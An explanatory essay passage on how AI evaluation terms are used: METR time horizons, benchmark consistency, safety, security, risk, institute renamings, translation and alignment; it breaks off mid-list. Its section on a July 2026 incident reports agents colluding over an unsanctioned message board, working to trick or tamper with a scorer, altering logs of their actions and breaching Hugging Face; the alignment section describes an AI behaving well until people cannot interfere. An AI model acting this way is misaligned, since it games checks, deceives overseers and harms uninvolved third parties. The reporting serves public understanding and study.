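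A test result records what happened when someone ran one version of a model under certain conditions. A certificate also needs a requirement, a judgement that the product meets it, someone accountable for that judgement, and a rule for what happens when the product changes. A journalist who writes that a model "passed its safety evaluation" usually assumes that all four are in place.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

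METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026. Summarizing this as "AI can do 27-hour tasks" is wrong in several ways.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out its standard method. Skilled people attempt each task, and the average of their successful times becomes the task's length. (METR uses the geometric mean, and for some tasks it has to estimate.) An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. In simplified notation,

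p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's time horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

The most basic mistake is to leave out "half the time", as Faisal did in the headline and opening of *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), an article about METR's new figures. If k were 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of success on tasks of 6 hours and 45 minutes, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Real curves differ between models, and METR does not publish 99% horizons because its tasks can't support them. But the horizon for reliable work is probably far below 27 hours.

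The 27-hour figure is the time a person would need, not the time the model works. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's standard tasks are self-contained, so that people and agents can start without background knowledge. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor, not an experienced employee. Someone who already knew the project might finish the same task much sooner.

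Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a screen and using a computer as a person does. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Tasks that call for judgement are harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although newer models had improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

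"Half the time" can mislead too, because it sounds as if the agent has an even chance of success on every task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the last group.

The time horizon estimate is also imprecise. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In March, METR (2026) found that fitting reasonable alternative curves could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and double their 80% horizons. These figures come from an older set of tasks, which METR considered unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours and has since replaced with a harder set.

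Two independent reanalyses suggest which uses of the measure are safest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A law regulating every model with a horizon above 24 hours would rely on the least certain part of the measurement.

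### One success and consistent success

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also deals with reliability. It describes a Google benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people and come in groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the exam questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues counted a family of question variants as solved only if a model was consistently right across variants and repeated tries, the average for the same five models fell to 85.8%.

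Simple multiplication accounts for most of the drop. If a model has a 97% chance of being right each time and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row with probability

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.885

or about 88.5%. The lower score therefore does not reveal a separate defect so much as show what 97% means for someone who needs several correct answers in a row. A clerk's assistant that copies four numbers from each form, with the same 97% accuracy on each, would make a mistake on more than one form in ten.

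Neither percentage is a general error rate for AI. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which failure would be surprising, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A company that uses a model only for text might see far fewer errors. If a regulation or contract requires "97% accuracy", its drafters should state whether the figure applies to single answers or whole jobs, and to which kind of material.

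### From tests of a model to behaviour in use

Even a perfect measurement of a model leaves out much of what determines how a product behaves. In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argued that researchers test models and then draw conclusions about products. ("Alignment" here means, roughly, that an AI behaves as people intend.) They write the behaviour in use, B, as a function of three things:

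B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model's weights. S is the "scaffolding" around the model, such as its standing instructions, memory and tools. C is the context, including the users and supervisors. A test that varies only M cannot determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

Two clinics could build different medical assistants from the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and shows the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, allergies and other medicines before it recommends anything. The second assistant is more careful, but a test of the model alone would show no difference between the two.

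Vishwarupe and colleagues had two outside coders examine the documents behind 11 alignment benchmarks to find out what the benchmarks measure. The coders scored each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 on eight features that matter in use, such as whether it measures how a model handles unclear requests, and they agreed on 92% of the scores. None of the benchmarks measured whether a model helps its user check an answer, for example by giving sources or admitting uncertainty. Only one earned even partial credit for measuring whether users can steer how the model reaches its answer.

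The researchers also ran an experiment with three leading models, four kinds of scaffolding and 180 transcripts. Instructions to help users verify answers raised one model to the top score on that feature but left another's score unchanged. A product designer therefore can't assume a safeguard that works with one model will work with another.

The argument about B is sound, but it shows only that a model test cannot settle how a product will behave. The test could still be a useful predictor. The coders studied what benchmarks claim to score and did not check how well the scores predict behaviour in real products. They also scored doubtful cases as zero, which makes the gaps look somewhat larger. The experiment is more direct evidence, but it had only 15 transcripts for each combination of model and scaffolding if they were evenly divided.

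### The Hugging Face break-in

An evaluation can also have consequences outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents through ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Some of the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI first announced that two of its models had escaped from a locked-down test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw and breached Hugging Face to steal the test's answers (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*). One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

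Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later gave a fuller account, which Greenblatt summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. Within hours they had a general way to produce the hidden text. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would fail them if it detected the cheating, so they worked hard to make it look legitimate.

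The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined it. In their written reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some did want the answers to particular tasks, so OpenAI's first explanation was incomplete rather than false. Locking away the answers would not have removed the more common motive. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

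The investigation was narrow. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the full extent of the damage. Before the report came out, OpenAI said in a presentation that its agents had used such message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems had continued after 13 July. The Decoder reported that, before the investigation, METR had called for companies to log such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst or review the company's findings.

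Hearing that the incident happened "during a cybersecurity evaluation" would have reassured many readers. People expect a test to be contained, and a professional red team has rules of engagement that keep it away from other people's computers. In machine learning, however, an evaluation is only a model, some tasks and a way of scoring the results. The term does not imply containment, and an agent that can attack a practice target may also be able to attack a real one. In this case the test also gave the agents a motive, since they were trying to influence their scores.

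### Critical safety incidents in California law

Whether the break-in was a "critical safety incident" under California's SB 53 depends on whether it fits one of the law's four kinds, which Counsel Stack sets out in full:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
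3. the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. the kind described earlier, in which a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first and third kinds do not seem to fit the break-in, because the published accounts report no death or injury. The second is closer, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control. But the definition also requires a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, and nobody has reported harm on that scale.

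The fourth kind does not require an injury, but it excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The law does not define "evaluation". Without this exclusion, researchers who test whether a model would deceive them might have to report to the state each time it did, which would discourage such tests.

OpenAI could argue that its agents were instructed to hack as part of a test, but this defence looks weak given the law's wording. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, whereas ExploitGym was meant to measure skill at breaking into programs. The agents also went beyond the test and attacked a company that had no part in it. The defence would be much stronger if the legislature had excluded everything that happens "during an evaluation".

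OpenAI would have a better argument about whom the agents meant to deceive. The agents tried to alter records of their own actions, which could count as subverting the company's monitoring. But Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and mainly tried to deceive the automatic scorer. A court would have to decide whether fooling a company's software is deception "against the frontier developer" and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

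California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). In July, an OpenAI spokesperson had told Nolan that the incident was "unprecedented". The two descriptions are compatible, since a careful company should expect some events that have never happened before. If the state is right, the agents' taking a test does little to excuse OpenAI, which chose the task and ran the environment. The state could also cite the company's statement about message boards in May, though much would depend on when OpenAI learned of them.

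## Safety, security and risk

Engineers treat the July break-in as a safety failure at OpenAI, because the company's agents caused harm that nobody there had intended. It was also a security breach at Hugging Face, because an attacker was inside the company's systems. Safety and security specialists both talk about "risk" as well, but engineers, managers and European legislators assess it in different ways.

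### Safety in engineering and product law

For engineers who build railways or chemical plants, safety concerns a system's effects on its surroundings. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines it as preventing a system from affecting its environment in an undesirable or harmful way, usually to protect lives, nature or assets.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises the people who write international standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A chainsaw can be safe in this sense even though it can always injure its user, because society accepts some risk in return for a saw that cuts. Because many people take "safe" as a promise of no risk, the guide discourages using the word as a label and prefers "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

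In product law, safety also depends on how consumers behave and what they expect. Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, a product is safe if it presents no risk, or only the minimum risks compatible with its use, under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions. A toymaker therefore has to account for toddlers chewing its toys. The regulation also covers some security problems, since a heater that a stranger can turn up over the internet may be unsafe.

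The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. It treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court usually decides whether a product is defective after someone has suffered damage, whereas an engineer has to decide beforehand what level of risk is tolerable.

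### AI safety as a field of research

"Safety" is also the name of an AI research field, and researchers disagree about what belongs to it. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a broad answer called the Safety Conception. On this view, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.

| Where the word is used | What it means | What it covers |
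|---|---|---|
| System safety engineering, in Khlaaf's definition | Preventing a system from harming its surroundings | People, nature and assets, even when the system works as designed |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Freedom from risk that is not tolerable | Injury, ill health, and damage to property or the environment |
| EU product safety law | No risk, or only the minimum compatible with the product's use | Consumers' health and safety in foreseeable use |
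| EU product liability law | The safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires | Products that have caused damage |
| AI safety, in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition | Research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI | Any harm, from biased decisions to mass death |

Only the last row describes a field of research. A company that announces an investment in AI safety is therefore not claiming that its product is safe.

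The Safety Conception covers research on bias, misinformation and privacy breaches, as well as on AI-assisted terrorism and systems that escape human control. It excludes research on whether a government may legitimately let an algorithm judge its citizens, because that question is about power rather than harm. It also excludes work on how AI could give people better political representation, because that work aims to do good rather than prevent harm.

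Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many AI safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but often work with a narrower one. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophes that future systems might cause. As evidence that people use it, they cite a 2024 study of the field's culture, which reported that practitioners are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". The Engineering Conception makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, so a project counts only if it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

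They judge each of the three conceptions by whether it explains why the field's standard projects belong together and whether using it would help to reduce harm. The Catastrophic Conception does badly on the first criterion because most technical work studies existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. The Engineering Conception would exclude well-known philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, along with proposals to license large models.

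On the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that either restriction would push aside useful projects and keep knowledgeable people out of policy discussions. They also warn that a developer could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. They answer the objection that a broad field would neglect catastrophes by arguing that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it would not.

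Their argument about explanation is the stronger of the two. In their practical argument, they compare a community that ranks every project by the harm it prevents with two communities that work under a restriction, so the first is almost guaranteed to do better. A real funder with a broad remit would have to rank projects on poor evidence, and might favour work on the harms that are easiest to measure. A broad definition also makes promises less informative, because a company could fulfil a pledge to fund "AI safety" with work on biased job adverts or on biological weapons.

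The scope of "AI safety" has also changed for tactical reasons, according to *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an essay by a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute. In this account, people worried about human extinction adopted the term around 2015 to make their concern respectable by grouping it with problems such as self-driving car crashes. Some of them later promoted "AI existential safety" to recover the narrower meaning. This is one participant's recollection, but it helps explain why listeners may understand "AI safety" either way today.

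### Why a system that meets its requirements can be unsafe

Khlaaf's concern is that AI developers often treat a system as safe because it does what people intended. Trail of Bits, a security company, published her paper on 7 March 2023, a week before OpenAI released GPT-4. (A copy posted to a preprint server in June 2026 can make it look newer.)

She distinguishes two kinds of requirement. A system requirement states what a system must do to satisfy the people who commissioned it, while a safety requirement limits the harm it may do. Her example is a self-driving car approaching a turn:

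- The system requirement is that the car gets into the appropriate lane for the turn.
- The safety requirement is that it does not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, decelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

Braking at that rate slows a vehicle by about 7 km/h every second. If the car cuts sharply in front of a motorcyclist and then makes its turn, it meets the first requirement but breaks the second. Checking more often that the car reaches the right lane would not reveal the problem.

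Khlaaf then applies the distinction to alignment, a word with several senses of its own:

1. Under the definition she quotes, an AI system is aligned if its goals and behaviour reliably match human values.
2. Engineers already write down what people intend and need as system requirements, so alignment is one of those.
3. Safety work concerns the harm that may result when a system meets its requirements, or when it fails while trying to.
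4. Showing that a system is aligned therefore does not show that it is safe.

The "helpful-only" models that some companies use internally are an extreme case, because a model that writes working malware when an employee asks for it has fully met its requirement.

An alignment researcher could reply that human values include not endangering motorcyclists, so a fully aligned car would have waited. Khlaaf anticipates this reply and rightly argues that even well-intentioned specifications lead to harms that nobody explored, so someone still has to search for hazards and assess the risk of each.

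Her further claim that alignment should not count as part of safety is harder to accept. Her own definition of safety includes failures that happen while a system tries to meet its intent, and a model that pursues a goal its developers never meant to give it seems to be such a failure. Evidence of alignment is therefore relevant to safety, though not enough to establish it.

Her approach also shows why it is hard to call a general-purpose model safe. Engineers assess a self-driving car for its "operational design domain", the conditions in which it is meant to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets in snow. General-purpose models have no such defined conditions, so Khlaaf recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use. By this standard, a developer could defend the claim that its model is safe for summarising meeting notes, but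 not that it is safe in general.

### Security and the adversary

Security assumes that someone is trying to cause harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) explains how this differs from safety, using the example of a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line might garble the message by accident, so Alice adds a checksum, a number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if he gets a different number, he knows the message has changed.

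A checksum doesn't stop an attacker, who can rewrite the message and calculate a new checksum to match. Protecting against this requires a code that depends on a secret key shared only by the sender and the recipient. The two methods would look equally good in a test with random noise, which is why security engineers don't accept a record of few accidents as evidence of security.

Lin and colleagues define AI security as an AI system's resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, and AI safety as its avoidance of unintended harm. A medical system can be secure against data theft but unsafe because its advice is biased. If a hacker could take control of a self-driving car remotely, the car is insecure even if it is safe in ordinary traffic.

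Khlaaf instead separates the two words by the direction of the harm. Safety protects the surroundings from the system, and security protects the system from its surroundings. The two tests usually give the same result, but they can differ over misuse. When a criminal tricks a chatbot into writing malware, there is an adversary, so Lin and colleagues class the problem as security. But the system harms the outside world, which makes it a safety problem by Khlaaf's test. The *International AI Safety Report* also counts malicious use under safety. Two officials could therefore agree that a chatbot must refuse such requests and still disagree about which of their departments should pay for the work.

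The Hugging Face break-in is hard to classify with a test based on intent, because the agents searched methodically for a way in although no person had told them to attack the company. It is easier to classify with Khlaaf's test, under which the same event can be a safety failure for the system that does the damage and a security failure for the system that is damaged.

"AI security" has two senses. Engineers use it to mean protecting AI systems from attack, for instance by preventing the theft of a model's weights. Governments often use it to mean protecting the country from threats that AI makes possible, such as new weapons or cyberattacks. A model that helps its lawful owner design a pathogen may be secure in the engineers' sense and still be a grave threat to national security. The theft of a shop's customer-service model would be a security failure in the engineers' sense but would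 not seriously threaten the country.

### Three definitions of risk

ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management for organisations, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are those of the organisation. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, where harm means injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act uses almost the same words as Guide 51 but does not define "harm".

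Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan, and the system wrongly turns down many reliable applicants from one ethnic minority.

| Definition of risk | What the assessor looks for | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Effects on the bank's objectives, good or bad | Lost customers and possible fines, weighed against cheaper and faster decisions |
| Guide 51 | Injury, ill health, or damage to property or the environment | Little or no risk |
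| EU AI Act | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | A serious risk, because discrimination is both likely and grave |

The AI Act's result differs so much from Guide 51's because the Act takes a broader view of harm. Its recitals describe harm as "material or immaterial", including psychological, societal and economic harm. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, including most credit-scoring systems, to assess risks to fundamental rights. A safety engineer who recognised the formula in Article 3(2) could easily carry over Guide 51's narrower idea of harm and leave discrimination out of the assessment.

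The result under ISO 31000 depends on the bank's objectives. If one of them is to treat customers fairly, its managers may reach the same conclusion as under the AI Act. If they care mainly about costs, they could follow the standard carefully and still decide to keep the system. A statement that a company "manages AI risk" does not specify whose losses the company counted.

The EU AI Act also mentions safety and fundamental rights separately, so biased lending is a risk under the Act but not necessarily a safety problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, however, would count research to prevent it as AI safety.

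Even people who use the same formula need numbers to put into it. In Khlaaf's example of a language model whose output encodes bias, she rates the severity as critical and the likelihood as "occasional", a category that spans a factor of 100, from one in 1,000 to one in ten. Engineers can measure how often a valve fails, but Khlaaf points out that the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns, not what it learns.

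The meaning of "catastrophic risk" varies even more. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for harm to people at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which American experts wrote for unofficial talks with Chinese counterparts, requires an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population or make half of its infrastructure or habitable land unusable. In the United States, 20% of the population is nearly 70 million people, more than a million times California's figure.

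### The renaming of the British and American institutes

On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, announcing the change in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. On 3 June the American government said its AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set out the new centre's tasks.

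| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Any focus on bias or freedom of speech | Limits on innovators from "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security |
| What would stay | Research on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons | A place within NIST, the federal standards agency, and work with companies to test their models |
| What would be new | A team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office | An emphasis on foreign AI systems and on resisting foreign rules that it considers burdensome |

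The British announcement seems to contradict itself. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change", yet the same page listed subjects the institute would not focus on. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its focus had been on security from the start, which could reconcile the two statements. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias, and that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The institute's remit therefore still included loss of control under its new name.

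The press mostly reported a break with the past. eWeek contrasted the new remit with the institute's stated goal in 2023 to explore all the risks, including social harms. The most dramatic headline was *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), but Meyer writes that the institute was originally set up to tackle "security risks", including biological weapons and loss of control over a superintelligence. This supports Hogarth's account better than it supports the headline. The clearest change was to the institute's stated scope, which had included social harms and now excluded bias.

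Writing for the research institute AI Now, Khlaaf (2025) objected on different grounds in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. She welcomed signs that the renamed body might examine the use of AI in defence, where attackers could extract sensitive data from a model. But she warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to systems being approved before they were ready, and she called for evaluation insulated from industry partnerships. The British government announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day.

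The American statement used both senses of "AI security". CAISI was to help improve the security of AI systems and to test whether AI capabilities threatened national security. One task, checking foreign models for hidden backdoors, combined the two, since a backdoor is both a flaw in an AI system and a possible route for an attack on the country. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those from cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The statement did not mention loss of control, and an official could use the word "demonstrable" to set that subject aside until there was firmer evidence.

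Supporters saw continuity in the change. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation, and found Lutnick's statement somewhat contradictory. Lutnick had said that national security standards would no longer limit innovators, and in the next sentence that CAISI would keep AI systems secure to those standards.

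Carson and Carvao may both be right, because much of the testing could continue while its official justification changed. The former research director's essay gives one reason for such changes, arguing that the Trump administration and technology interests used the association of "AI safety" with "wokeness" to dismiss wider concerns, and that this led to some rebranding as "AI security".

### Languages with one word for safety and security

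Britain's change of name would be almost invisible in German, because *Sicherheit* means both safety and security and the natural translation of either name is *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*. Chinese *anquan* also covers both. Specialists can be more precise by adding another word, as in the Chinese terms for food safety and network security, but "AI *anquan*" remains ambiguous.

A United Nations resolution of March 2024 shows how translators deal with the problem. The English version is the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which countries adopted without a vote, as the UN General Assembly records. Its three adjectives became something different in each of these languages:

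- The German version, the UN General Assembly's *Nutzung der Möglichkeiten sicherer und vertrauenswürdiger Systeme der künstlichen Intelligenz* (2024), has only two adjectives. *Sicher* stands for both "safe" and "secure".
- The Chinese version, the UN General Assembly's *抓住安全、可靠和值得信赖的人工智能系统带来的机遇，促进可持续发展* (2024), keeps three, but the second means "reliable" rather than "secure".
- The Russian version, the UN General Assembly's *Использование возможностей безопасных, защищенных и надежных систем искусственного интеллекта* (2024), also has three and uses a word meaning "protected" for "secure".

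The Chinese solution causes a small problem later in the text. The English resolution lists "reliable" among the qualities of safe, secure and trustworthy systems. The Chinese translators used the same word there as in the title, so their version says in effect that reliable systems must be reliable. In a later paragraph on safeguards, they translated "security" in "artificial intelligence systems security" as *anquan*, the word they had used for "safe" in the title.

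The English text of the resolution encourages users to report "artificial intelligence incidents", but the German text has *Sicherheitsvorfälle*, or safety and security incidents. A recruitment system that unfairly rejected women could count as an AI incident in English, but many German readers would not call it a *Sicherheitsvorfall*. The difference has no legal effect because the resolution is not binding and German is not an official UN language. In a binding rule, the same choice of word could decide what a company had to report.

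A more consequential example is the Chinese Communist Party's decision at its Third Plenum, a major policy meeting, in July 2024. The official English translation, quoted in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024), calls for oversight systems to "ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese word translated as "safety" is *anquan*, which can also mean "security". The same translation renders biological *anquan* as "biosafety and biosecurity", giving both meanings for biology but only one for AI.

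Sheehan inferred from the surrounding text that the clause probably referred to large-scale threats to public safety. It comes directly after a clause on cybersecurity, in a passage about disasters, food and drugs, and biological threats, while the Party's concerns about AI-generated content appear elsewhere. Official commentary left the details unclear. One explainer mentioned employment and privacy, while an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology".

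Early Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required what Sheehan translates as "safety/security evaluations", meant to stop politically sensitive content and protect certain economic and social rights. A Western official who heard that a Chinese model had passed an AI safety evaluation might assume that evaluators had tested whether it would help users with biological weapons, when they had checked its answers about politics.

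Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the title of a February 2024 technical document for Chinese generative AI services as "basic safety requirements", while the official English title uses "security" instead of "safety". The document's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values". It also includes discrimination, which British ministers have placed outside the focus of their AI Security Institute.

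Better translation would not remove every difference. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that important parts of the Chinese state's view of AI safety and security are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". The American and Chinese governments could settle on an English word for *anquan* and still disagree about whether criticism of the Party is a danger.

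The Brookings glossary grew out of unofficial talks on AI and national security that American and Chinese experts have held since 2019. Brookings (2025) reports that the participants found early on that the lack of shared definitions limited how precisely they understood each other. Each side then wrote a glossary to show the other what it meant by its terms. The American glossary defines "catastrophic risk", "loss of control" and "trustworthy AI", but has no separate entry for "safety" or "security". In May 2026, the two countries' leaders agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Interpreters there will have to choose between "safety" and "security" each time a Chinese official says *anquan*.

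## Alignment: with whose intentions or values

Khlaaf treats alignment as a requirement that a system do what people intend, but people intend different things. A company may want its chatbot to keep users talking, a student may want it to write an essay, and the student's teacher may want it to refuse. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that alignment is usually described as AI acting in accordance with human intentions or values, without specifying which values or whose.

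### From controlling future AI to following instructions

Researchers began to write about "aligning" AI around 2014, when they were asking how people could control future systems far more capable than those of the time. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, dates the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used it in a 2016 talk at Stanford. Some of the people involved recall that the institute wanted a more neutral name than its earlier phrase, "friendly AI". *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, finds that sociologists already used "alignment" in much the same sense. Yudkowsky's talk did not cite them, and the post presumes that he took the word from ordinary intellectual conversation.

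*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, describes the original alignment problem as making an AI that people can safely delegate to and trust not to act against them. Most AI researchers ignored the problem or thought it silly to discuss the intentions of software.

In this account, GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, changed their minds. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of text from the internet. If someone typed a list of fruits with their French names and ended with "apple", GPT-3 would probably add "pomme". But it did not reliably follow a plain request to translate a word. Developers needed a way to make it use its abilities when asked.

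OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper described such a method, which fine-tunes a model on people's judgements of its answers. According to Jha and colleagues, the paper describes models whose output is untruthful, toxic or unhelpful as "not aligned with their users". A chatbot that gave the wrong date for a battle could now count as misaligned, even though the error involves no loss of control over the system.

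The essay distinguishes getting a model to do what people want from getting it to *want* to do what they want. A model can fail to do what people want simply because it doesn't know how. In 2018 the researcher Paul Christiano had already proposed calling an AI aligned with someone if it is *trying* to do what that person wants, so an honest mistake would not count as an alignment failure.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that the many definitions of alignment are not all compatible. It gives a common definition that covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour, but adds that scientists mostly don't know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any. Much current research therefore aims only at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

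### Three kinds of alignment

Jha and colleagues start from the grammar of the word "aligned". Calling something aligned means that it agrees with something else, so anyone who uses the word should be able to say what they are aligning and with what. Their paper developed from Grietzer's (2024) essay *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, written for the AI Objectives Institute, a young organisation that had had trouble with the word when trying to explain its mission.

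They identify three ideals, each of which answers the two questions differently:

| Ideal | What people are trying to align | With what | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure on particular tasks | The developer's intentions | No particular source; the aim is good performance |
| Social judiciousness | AI in realistic use, together with the people and institutions around it | A moral or social standard from outside the company | AI that is bad at its task, or good at a harmful one |
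| Takeover avoidance | The outcomes that very advanced AI works towards | Any outcomes that do not involve taking control from people | AI that is highly capable and works towards the wrong thing |

A recommendation system shows how the first two ideals differ. If its designers want clicks and it gets them, it is reliable, but it fails the social standard if it does so by making teenagers compulsive users or by feeding people ever angrier political videos. This failure can happen without any technical mistake, and it may not be visible in the software alone.

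Takeover avoidance concerns an AI that works towards a goal its developers did not choose. If such an AI were capable enough, it would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer interfere. Good behaviour in ordinary tests is therefore weak evidence of takeover avoidance, though it is the main evidence of task reliability.

The paper's formal definition of takeover avoidance is looser than the wording in its table. Under the formal definition, a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world", which would also cover an AI that optimizes only to defraud a single person. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete. For example, "bidirectional" alignment, in which people and AI systems adapt to each other, arguably doesn't fit any of the three listed.

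### Why reducing false outputs can help one ideal and harm another

Language models sometimes state invented facts with confidence, a fault known as hallucination. Reducing it looks like progress under any definition. Jha and colleagues argue that it may not be:

1. A developer wants correct answers, so a model that invents fewer facts does better on task reliability.
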